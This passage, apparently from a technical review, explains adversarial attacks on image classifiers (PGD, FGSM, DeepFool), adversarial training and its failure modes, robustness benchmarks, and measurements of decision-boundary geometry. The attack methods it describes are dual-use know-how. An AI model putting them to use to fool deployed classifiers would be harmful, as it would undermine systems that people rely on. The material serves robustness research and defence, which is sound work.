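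At the first step, gradient alignment (the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps) averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which is far more robust at the larger budget. This difference could mislead, because alignment measures how straight the path is, not how far it has to go to reach the boundary. On a two-class linear classifier, alignment is always exactly 1, whatever the margin.

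The step at which an image was first misclassified distinguished the networks because it marks when the image crossed the decision boundary. The share of images not misclassified by the last step is the robust accuracy from one random start, measured only on images that were classified correctly before the attack. The earlier steps show when the other images were first misclassified.

However, Durgule's case against loss curves is weaker than it looks, because it compares curves recorded at ε = 0.1 with robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, where the two networks differ by 60 percentage points. At 0.1 their accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are unsurprising. The step of first failure cannot separate the networks by much at this budget either, since roughly 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survive even the attack with three starts. Durgule also recorded runs at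 0.2 but presents only those at 0.1. Durgule tested only one small architecture on one dataset and did not use AutoAttack. Larger networks on colour photographs may fail differently.

### Training on the perturbed images

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the perturbed images. For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. It then runs PGD on the next batch against the new weights. With seven steps of PGD, each adjustment takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

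This might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers that maximum. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximum, but a ReLU network's loss is not continuously differentiable and PGD only approximates the maximum. In their experiments, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

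With two classes and a margin m whose gradient g is constant within the budget ε, the inner maximum is log(1 + exp(ε‖g‖₁ − m)), as for logistic regression. Ordinary training lowers log(1 + exp(−m)), which does not depend on the slope ‖g‖₁, so a network can reach a low loss with a large margin and an even larger slope. Adversarial training has to raise the margin relative to the slope.

In the two-pixel example, PGD finds the point (1, 0), where the loss is 0.74. Training on that point with the true label raises the margin there, for instance by making the slope in u less steep. If the slope were −0.9 instead of −1.1, the lowest margin within the budget would be 0.08, so no allowed perturbation would cross the decision boundary. Training on FGSM's point, (1, 1), would change the network less, because the network already classifies that image correctly, with a loss of 0.44.

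You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, give a bound that does not assume a constant gradient. Let z be the network's scores for the original image and z′ its scores for the perturbed one. Then

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. The bound holds because the cross-entropy is convex in the scores and its curvature never exceeds ½. The first term is the loss on the original image. The second is approximately the perturbation times the gradient with respect to the pixels, so it is small where the loss is flat. The third is small if the perturbation barely changes the scores. A network that keeps all three small must have a low loss on the perturbed image. You and Lee used the right-hand side as a training loss, and it made several cheap forms of adversarial training more robust.

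Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied how adversarial training changes the inside of a network. In their architecture, each unit has a gate that opens or closes depending on which side of a flat surface the image lies, so they could directly measure the distance from an image to every surface. This is not possible in an ordinary deep network. They trained networks with four layers of 128 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, many of the surfaces lay farther from the images, and 40 steps of PGD flipped fewer gates. Switching off the gates with the most distant surfaces greatly reduced robust accuracy.

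The decision boundary depends on which gates are open, but these surfaces are not the boundary itself. Rao and colleagues used two-dimensional points so that they could draw the case, with a gap between the classes wide enough for the budget of 0.3. Only the adversarially trained network classified the perturbed points correctly, and its internal surfaces again lay farther from the data than the ordinary network's.

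### The first networks that withstood PGD

In 2017 many researchers thought the inner maximisation was intractable because the loss has many local maxima within the budget. The main evidence against this was that runs from 100,000 random starts reached very similar losses, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues also checked that the runs had ended at separate maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

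Madry et al. inferred that an attacker using only gradients is unlikely to find a perturbation with much higher loss than PGD finds, so a network trained against PGD should also resist other gradient-based attacks. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist that gradients do not lead to. Their inference also applies to the loss, not the margin, and Croce and Hein later found more boundary crossings by changing the objective.

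The results were good for their time. An ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The adversarially trained version scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87.3% after adversarial training and 95.2% after ordinary training.

Transfer attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were much weaker than direct ones. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD was 50.0% when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, 64.2% when they came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a version with ordinary training. The perturbations that push images across the ordinary network's boundary hardly affect the adversarially trained one.

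Network size mattered a great deal. A very small MNIST network, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers, learned the digits well in ordinary training, but after training against PGD it gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a robust boundary needs a more complicated shape because it has to pass between the boxes around the training images, not just between the images themselves. Larger networks had lower losses on perturbed images and were more resistant to transfer attacks.

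### Training with a single step

Because PGD makes training several times slower, many researchers have tried to replace it with a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM images works at small budgets, where the loss is nearly linear, but gives no robustness against PGD at larger ones. The network learns to handle the limited set of points that FGSM produces. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen, since the bend puts the corner at (1, 1) on the correct side but leaves (1, 0) on the wrong one.

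The failure often comes suddenly, partway through training, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) compares several fast methods on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. MultiGrad's robust accuracy was 43.3% when trained at a budget of 8/255 and 36.7% at 12/255, but 0% at 16/255. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 74.9% at 16/255, slightly higher than at 12/255, so that measure would not have revealed the collapse. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the step, still had a robust accuracy of 29.2% at 16/255.

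In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest one-step configuration still collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard against the collapse, none of the four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That is about half a percentage point higher than the best earlier fast method, and the only method that did better in the comparison was a multi-step one that needs several times as much computation.

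### Training guided by the crossing

Standard adversarial training runs PGD for a fixed number of steps whether or not the image has crossed the boundary. Three other methods take the crossing into account.

Zhang and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the image crosses the boundary. In the linear example with a budget of 0.1, the classifier would train on the image from the third step, whose margin is −0.94, instead of the one from the fourth, whose margin is −1.92. This is meant to lose less clean accuracy, because correcting the less extreme image need not move the boundary as far towards the natural images of the other class. The risk is that the network never trains on the worst points within the budget, although the min-max objective requires it to.

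Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) keeps the full attack but weights each image according to how many steps it needs to cross the decision boundary. Images that cross in fewer steps get more weight because they are assumed to lie closer to the boundary. The step count is the same quantity as Durgule's step of first failure, and it is a coarse measure of distance. If the margin falls at a steady rate and each step is 0.25, an image whose boundary lies at 0.76 and another whose boundary lies at 1.0 both cross at the fourth step.

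GAIRAT looked more robust than standard adversarial training when tested with PGD. Later attacks multiplied its scores by a constant before computing the gradient, and found many perturbations that crossed the decision boundary but that the usual attack had missed. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from PGD's difficulty in using the gradient of the loss, as with the classifier that Croce and Hein rescaled.

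Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART) tries to control how the boundary moves during training. If a change in the weights raises the margin by a small amount Δ at the boundary point nearest to an image, the boundary moves away from the image by about Δ/‖g‖₁ in ℓ∞ distance, where g is the gradient of the margin at that point. In the linear example, where ‖g‖₁ is 39.2, raising the margin by 0.392 moves the boundary back by 0.01. A single change in the weights can move the boundary away from some images and towards others, and standard adversarial training does both. DyART gives priority to the images closest to the boundary.

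A DyART network has kept most of its accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 results from March 2026 and lists the DyART network with 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69% clean accuracy. Entries also differ in network size and training data, so this result does not show how much of the robustness comes from steering the boundary.

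### The best robust accuracy and its cost

As of late 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 appears to be 75.28%, from a very large convolutional network called WideResNet-94-16. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks it first among 98 robust models from RobustBench. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy at the same perturbation limit, even though the attack was weaker.

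Most of that robustness comes from adversarial training. The underlying network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), already had 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added the remaining 1.57 points without retraining the network, by placing a filter before each activation function, the non-linear step in a layer. If a feature value is within a set number of standard deviations of its channel's average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. Other values stay unchanged. Small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

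The extra points call for some caution because the gradient through the filter is zero wherever it replaces a value. This could make gradient-based attacks less effective at finding crossings without removing the crossings themselves. AutoAttack partly guards against this because one of its four attacks, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the image and needs no gradient.

Bunzel also measured how far the defended models fall below undefended ones in clean accuracy. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.50%, and the record network is 5.90 percentage points below it. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap, 4.27 points, and the average for all 98 models is 12.01 points. Part of this average gap comes from weaker architectures. When Bunzel compared the models with undefended networks of the same or a similar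 architecture, it fell to 7.59 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap to similar architectures is 17.47 points.

AutoAttack lowers the record network's accuracy on the test images from 93.6% to 75.28%, so it still pushes about one natural image in five across the decision boundary.

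## Residual networks whose boundaries were measured

The first-order crossing condition treats a network's margin as linear near an image, and therefore treats the nearest decision boundary as flat. Several groups have tested this on trained networks by measuring how far the boundary lies from natural images, in how many directions it lies close, and how sharply it bends. Unless stated otherwise, distances in this section are ℓ2 lengths for pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level gives a length of 0.22.

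### The shortest way across

DeepFool is an attack that also estimates an image's distance to the decision boundary. For two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the margin m and its gradient g at the current image and move by −m·g/‖g‖₂², which would reach the boundary if the margin were linear. They recompute m and g after each step and repeat until the label changes. With more classes, they compute the step towards each other class and take the shortest. At the end they lengthen the whole perturbation by 2%, because the image often stops on the boundary.

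The attack usually needed fewer than three steps. A linear margin would need only one, so these networks were close to linear over the short distance to the boundary. The average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and 2.3% on NIN, a small CIFAR-10 network. The slower search that Szegedy and colleagues used gave 2.4% on NIN, which suggests that both methods came near the true minimum, although neither guarantees it.

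FGSM needed 12% on NIN, about five times as much, but this comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage. Its sign step is designed for an ℓ∞ budget and makes the perturbation longer in ℓ2 than it needs to be. FGSM also used one budget for all images, large enough to get 90% of them mislabelled, whereas DeepFool fits its perturbation to each image. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, the gap on NIN shrank to a factor of three.

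### Random directions

Fawzi and colleagues extended their √d rule for random perturbations from linear classifiers to classifiers with curved boundaries. To measure the curvature, they take the largest ball at each boundary point that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero.

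Suppose the boundary lies at distance r from the image and the attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace that has m of the image's d dimensions. If κr is below roughly 0.2m/d, the attacker needs a perturbation of length about r√(d/m), as in the linear case. This condition is strict, since for a subspace with 1% of the image's dimensions, the smallest ball must have a radius of at least 500r.

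Fawzi and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with measured lengths on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the measured length was 1.04 times the prediction for VGG-19, an ImageNet network, and 1.10 times for a small CIFAR-10 network. The linear approximation therefore predicts lengths in random directions well.

They drew two-dimensional slices through the images, each containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction, rather than measure κ itself, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The boundaries looked nearly straight, except where the regions of several classes meet. Such slices would rarely reveal a bend that exists in only a few directions, and such bends do seem to exist. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions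 and significantly curved in very few.

### Fifty directions from each image

An attack looks for unusual directions, so the boundary's shape in those directions matters more than its average shape. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped the boundary near 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the adversarial training.

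For each image x, they first looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They then looked for the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50. Each search minimises

1/L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖₂

where L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term falls as the loss rises, and the second penalises long perturbations. A binary search sets the weight c. The solver must also satisfy three constraints: the perturbed image has the wrong label, its pixels stay between 0 and 1, and δ is perpendicular to every perturbation already found.

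Each solution gives an upper bound on the original image's distance to the boundary, because the classifier mislabels the solution and so the boundary lies between the two. A shorter perturbation may exist, because the solver can stop at a local optimum. The search is also greedy, so an inaccurate early direction restricts all later ones.

Paiton and colleagues report the ResNet-50 results as accuracies scaled to the full test set. Converted back to counts, they give the number of images, out of 100, that cross the boundary within a given length:

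| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25, slightly more than one brightness level per pixel, is enough to move nearly every image across the decision boundary in the first direction and 89 images in the tenth. The solver found all 50 directions for every image. Perturbations for the ordinary network were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at about the twentieth.

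Paiton and colleagues also checked whether the boundary was far away between these directions. They drew 100 random mixtures of the directions and located the boundary along each by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the crossing. The average distance grew smoothly as they added directions, with most of the growth coming from the first few. For one image, the average with all 50 directions was only 0.093. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them.

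These averages cover only crossings at valid pixel values, which could occur in as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. They measure how near the boundary is in the directions where an attacker can reach it, but give little information about the other directions.

The pattern is also weaker on handwritten digits. Paiton and colleagues call their MNIST results largely consistent with those on CIFAR-10, but the distance to the boundary grew much faster from one direction to the next on MNIST. A perturbation of length 2 moved about 98% of the digits across the ordinary network's boundary in the first direction, but only about 5% in the tenth. The solver found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, which leaves an attacker less room to change them.

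### Why a flat boundary is not enough

For a linear classifier with ten classes, an exact search would find at most nine directions, not 50. The image's class has at most nine flat boundaries with the other classes, and any direction at right angles to the shortest path to one of these boundaries runs parallel to it and never meets it.

An inexact search could find more, but only by missing much shorter perturbations. If ten perpendicular perturbations of length 0.25 all reached the same flat boundary, the boundary's true distance from the image would be at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.08. Paiton and colleagues' average distances in the first direction agree with earlier estimates from other attacks, so their search probably didn't often miss by that much.

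If the boundary bends gently towards the image, an attacker can cross it by moving at right angles to the shortest path to it. Suppose the boundary is part of a sphere enclosing the image, and the sphere's radius is ten times r, the distance from the image to the nearest boundary point. The attacker then crosses after moving 4.4r. If the boundary bends away from the image instead, this sideways move never crosses it.

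To measure the bending, Paiton and colleagues used principal curvatures. Let F be the score of the true class minus that of the rival class, g its gradient at a boundary point and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For a direction u of length 1 that runs along the boundary, the curvature is

−uᵀHu / ‖g‖₂

The curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away. The principal curvatures are the most extreme values in a set of mutually perpendicular directions, and they are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the shape operator. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 of them. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales H and g equally, so the curvature doesn't change. To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained separate networks with ELU, a smooth activation function, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

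Their formula was correct to rounding error on spheres, where every principal curvature equals 1 divided by the radius. They argue that earlier formulas are wrong, but the two they tested on spheres fail in very different ways. The formula in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) leaves out a normalisation of the gradient and gives values that are far off. The errors they list for a formula by Poole and colleagues are exactly what would result from including an extra curvature of zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. One extra zero would hardly matter among more than 3,000 curvatures.

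On CIFAR-10, every boundary point Paiton and colleagues examined had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary was more curved between a test image and its adversarial version than between two test images. It was also more curved in directions the solver found than in random ones. This explains how Fawzi and colleagues' formula can work so well for random subspaces even though the boundary bends where attacks reach it.

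The ordinary network's average curvature tended to be negative, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* also found. A boundary that bends away from the image on average can still be close to it in 50 directions if it bends around the image in some of them, or if several surfaces lie nearby. The measurements do not show how much each of these contributes.

Positive curvature may also explain universal perturbations, single perturbations that change the classifier's labels for most images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) shows that such perturbations exist if many images share a subspace in which the boundary bends around the images in most directions. Experiments on deep networks supported this assumption. Paiton and colleagues' directions differ for each image, so their result does not imply that one perturbation would work for all images.

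### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moved ResNet-50's boundary away from the images. A perturbation of length 0.5 in the first direction pushed all 100 images across the ordinary network's boundary, but only 28 across that of the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, more near the images than far from them. The two networks differed less in random directions than in the directions the solver found.

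*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) had earlier tested the reverse by fine-tuning networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss. As curvature fell, accuracy under attack rose, and the loss around each image came to resemble that of an adversarially trained network. Moosavi Dezfooli reports robustness comparable to that from adversarial training.

Low curvature cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the linear classifier of 3s and 7s had no curvature and was still easy to attack. A flatter boundary protects an image only if it is also far enough from the image. In addition, the penalty applies to the curvature of the loss, which can differ from that of the boundary.

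Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects boundary distance much more than the architecture does. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same boundary distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the larger had somewhat greater distances, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest, but the difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training.

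The evidence for this conclusion is fairly narrow. Both architectures are residual networks, and the adversarially trained pair also differed in training settings. The curvature measurements on the larger architecture covered only ten images and eight directions. Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network once, although five runs on MNIST gave similar results.

Ordinary accuracy may also be related to how much of the space around training images lies very near the boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates this share by sampling random points around the images. For convolutional networks, the share was usually smallest at or just below the level of dropout (randomly disabling units during training) that gave the best test accuracy.

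Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. The labels of the perturbed images became more varied for eight of the ten original classes with ResNet-50, and for six with the larger network. The perturbations for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also looked more meaningful. Some ships that it mistook for cars had acquired shapes like wheels.

The length of a perturbation alone does not show whether it would fool a person. One image of a ship could pass for a car after a perturbation of length 1.12, while an image of a horse was still clearly recognizable after one of length 1.2.

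### From a natural image to an adversarial one

Distances measured from the natural image show little about the region just beyond the boundary. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) explored that region in *Persistent Classification* by adding random Gaussian noise to images. An image's 0.7-persistence is the largest noise level up to which the classifier gives at least 70% of the noisy copies the same label as the image.

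Near a flat boundary, an image at distance t has a persistence of about 1.9t, whichever side it is on. Persistence should therefore fall steadily to zero along a straight line from a natural image to the boundary, then rise at the same rate as the line continues to an adversarial image. Bell and colleagues followed such a line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16, an ImageNet network, labelled an indigo bunting. Persistence instead dropped abruptly near the boundary. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, so that noise easily pushes the adversarial image out of its region.

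Averages over many goldfinch images fit this. For targeted PGD attacks on VGG16, persistence was 0.0145 for the natural images and 0.0012 for the adversarial ones. For AlexNet, an older network, it was 0.0162 and 0.0050. Part of the gap may arise because the adversarial images lie closer to the boundary than the originals do. When noise did change an adversarial image's label, the new label was often a third class rather than the original.

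Small networks behaved differently. On MNIST, the most heavily regularised single-layer network had an average persistence of 1.92 for natural digits and 12.22 for adversarial ones. The attack had to change the digits so much that the adversarial versions were more stable than the originals.

Despite the apparent conflict, these findings can be compatible with those of Paiton and colleagues, who reject the idea that adversarial examples are isolated or lie in sharp protrusions of the boundary. A region can be wide in 50 directions and still be narrow in most of the others. Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and Gaussian noise spreads over all of them.

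Bell and colleagues also measured the angle at which straight lines cross the boundary. They located a crossing by bisection, scattered 5,000 points very close to it, and attacked each one to find a nearby point on the boundary. They took the direction in which these boundary points varied least as the perpendicular to the boundary. Lines between two test images and lines from test images to adversarial ones both tended to cross at a slant, but the adversarial lines crossed at closer to a right angle.

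They conclude that high dimension is not the only cause of vulnerability, and that the slant of the boundary may contribute. The angles by themselves are weak evidence for this. In 784 dimensions, a line in a random direction meets a flat surface at an angle of only about 2 degrees, so high dimension alone would produce very slanted crossings. Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits supports the conclusion more directly.

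### How accurate PGD's direction has to be

On an ordinary network, PGD can cross the boundary even when its direction is far from that of the shortest path to the boundary. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every pixel has a length of 1.74, about seven times the 0.25 that was enough for 98 of the 100 images on the ordinary ResNet-50. If the boundary is roughly flat at a distance of 0.25, a perturbation of length 1.74 crosses it whenever the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path is less than 82 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity above 0.14. Random noise of the same length fails to cross because its typical cosine similarity with the shortest path is only 0.018.

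PGD does not follow the shortest ℓ2 path even with a perfect gradient, because taking the sign of each entry changes the direction. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, the sign vector has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the gradient, an angle of 37 degrees. Very different perturbations can succeed, which is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs ending at widely separated points.

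A perturbation needs a more accurate direction to cross the boundary of an adversarially trained network. If the boundary is roughly flat at a distance of 1, the same full-budget perturbation must lie within 55 degrees of the shortest path to it. Beyond a distance of about 1.39, even the sign vector of a perfect gradient does not reach it. Many of the images that an attacker can still push across such a boundary therefore require a fairly accurate direction, and for these the choice of loss and step size can decide whether PGD succeeds.

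## Images padded with constant pixels

One way to study why training leaves the decision boundary so close to natural images is to add input directions that carry no information about the class, then test whether PGD perturbs images along them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* by adding constant pixels to every image, which they call symmetry-breaking dimensional expansion.

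### The padding experiment

The procedure spreads the original pixels over a larger grid and fills the gaps with a constant. In the main experiment, the constant is 0 and the original pixels sit five places apart in each direction, so a CIFAR-10 image grows from 32 by 32 to 160 by 160 and 24 of every 25 pixels are padding. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these padded images and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The attack could change every pixel, including the padding. They then reset the padding to 0, left the perturbation on the original pixels, and classified the images again.

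| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Padded, no reset | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Padded, with reset | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% | 60.02% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy to easier optimisation. Resolution may also contribute. The network's first layer halves the width and height of its input, so it outputs 80 by 80 values per channel for a padded image but would output only 16 by 16 for an unpadded one.

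They conclude that the network's accuracy comes with steep slopes along the added pixels, and that the perturbation falls "almost entirely" on those pixels, but they don't report a measured share. The added pixels make up about 96% of the image, and a sign step moves every pixel by the same amount unless its gradient is zero. About 96% of the perturbation would therefore fall on them even if the network responded equally to all pixels. The table is also weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the unpadded network already had almost no robustness.

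Resetting the added pixels is better evidence, because it undoes only the changes to those pixels and most of the images are then classified correctly again. It works because the defender knows which pixels carry no information and what value each should have. The reset does not change a natural image, whose added pixels already have those values, so clean accuracy stays at 95.63%.

However, the 88.11% accuracy was measured against an attack that ignored the reset, so it is not the robust accuracy of the defended classifier. Bai and colleagues present the experiment as a study of geometry, not as a defence. An attacker who knew about the reset could compute a perturbation for the original pixels alone. With only ten steps, the basic iterative method already lowers accuracy after the reset more than PGD does with twenty.

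### Where the steep slopes come from

Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with other spacings and with other strides, where the stride is the number of pixels by which the first layer's 7-by-7 grid of weights moves between positions. These are the accuracies under PGD after the reset:

| Stride | Spacing 2 | Spacing 3 | Spacing 4 | Spacing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 81.57% | 12.67% | 88.11% |
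| 3 | 40.44% | 0.00% | 73.57% | 89.51% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 79.24% | 0.01% | 92.12% |

The reset fails completely only in the four cases where the stride is a multiple of the spacing. Bai and colleagues suggest that the first layer then samples the grid unevenly, which makes the network worse at learning that the added pixels are constant.

Shared weights offer a simpler explanation. In these four cases, the original pixels always fall under the same few weights, and the other weights multiply only zeros. The loss gives these other weights no gradient, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, reduces them to less than a ten-thousandth of their initial size over the 200 epochs. The network therefore barely responds to the added pixels. PGD has to change the original pixels to push an image across the boundary, and the reset leaves those changes in place.

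With a spacing of 5 and a stride of 2, each weight multiplies original pixels at some positions and added pixels at others. Training makes the weight large because processing the original pixels requires it, and an attacker can then exploit the same weight at the added pixels, which are 24 times as numerous. On this reading, the steep slopes along the added pixels result from the weights the network learns for the image itself, and training never penalises these slopes because the added pixels never vary.

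### Why ordinary images offer no such list

Few pixels in a photograph collection have the same value in every image. Photographs vary much less in some directions of pixel space than in others, but each of these directions combines many pixels. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 95% of the variance lies in 216 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 153 of 784 for MNIST.

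A defender could remove the remaining directions, but they contain the last 5% of the variance, which includes fine detail that may help to identify the class. The set of natural images is also curved, so the directions that lead away from it change from one image to the next.

Researchers often approximate this set with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trained one with a 128-value code on CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars. The rebuilt images differed from the originals by an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88, more than four times the length of a full 8/255 perturbation. This correction would change a natural image far more than the attack does.

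### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues studied data that lie exactly in a flat subspace P, as images padded with zeros do. The full space has d dimensions, and ℓ of them are perpendicular to P. Their network has m hidden neurons and one output,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

and the sign of N(x) gives the label. They assume that the entries of each wᵢ start as independent normal values with variance 1/d, and that each uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m with a random sign. Gradient descent trains only the wᵢ, on the logistic loss.

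The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training images, which all lie in P, so every update to wᵢ also lies in P. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random starting value during training. It has no effect on the loss, because ŵᵢ·x = 0 for every x in P, but it affects the output once an attacker moves the image out of P.

Their first theorem applies to any point x₀ in P, whether or not it was a training image. If x₀ activates k of the neurons, the part of the gradient of N perpendicular to P has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). This part of the gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active neurons. Which neurons are active depends only on the trained parts of the weights, so the ŵᵢ in the sum are still independent normal vectors. The sum has ℓ entries, each with variance k/(md), so its squared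 length is close to kℓ/(md).

For images padded as in the main experiment, ℓ/d is 0.96. If half of the neurons are active, the typical length of this gradient is √(0.5 × 0.96) = 0.69. For an image with N(x₀) = 2, the boundary is then 2/0.69 = 2.9 away by a linear estimate. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 73,728 added values, changes each one by less than three brightness levels.

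A large gradient does not guarantee a crossing. The second theorem proves that a crossing exists if ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With probability at least 1 − 5(m·exp(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d), a perturbation z perpendicular to P changes the label of x₀ and has a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to N(x₀).

When N(x₀) is positive, Melamed and colleagues construct z by adding up the ŵᵢ of all neurons with negative uᵢ, subtracting those of all neurons with positive uᵢ, and multiplying the result by a number α. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so wᵢ·z is roughly αℓ/d for every negative neuron and −αℓ/d for every positive one. The perturbation therefore never raises the output of a positive neuron. Each active negative neuron lowers N by about αℓ/(d√m), and α is large enough that all k′ of them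 together lower it by about 8N(x₀). This is more than is needed to cross the boundary, which allows for the small overlaps between the vectors. The proof cannot use a step along the gradient, because that would leave out the inactive neurons, some of which might then switch on and raise N.

The direction of z is the same for every image with the same label, and only its length varies, so the theorem also produces a universal perturbation. If ℓ/d and k′/m stay constant as d grows, the perturbation for an image with the smallest margin is much shorter than the image when d is large. This is because images with entries of constant size have a length proportional to √d, while training almost stops once N(x) reaches about log²(d) on the training images, because the gradient of the loss is by then tiny.

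The guarantee covers few real networks, because the condition on ℓ allows at most 112 hidden neurons for the padded images. For MNIST, it would allow only three, even if the images lay exactly in the 153 dimensions that hold 95% of their variance. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also loose. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′, the upper bound for the padded images is 46 times |N(x₀)|.

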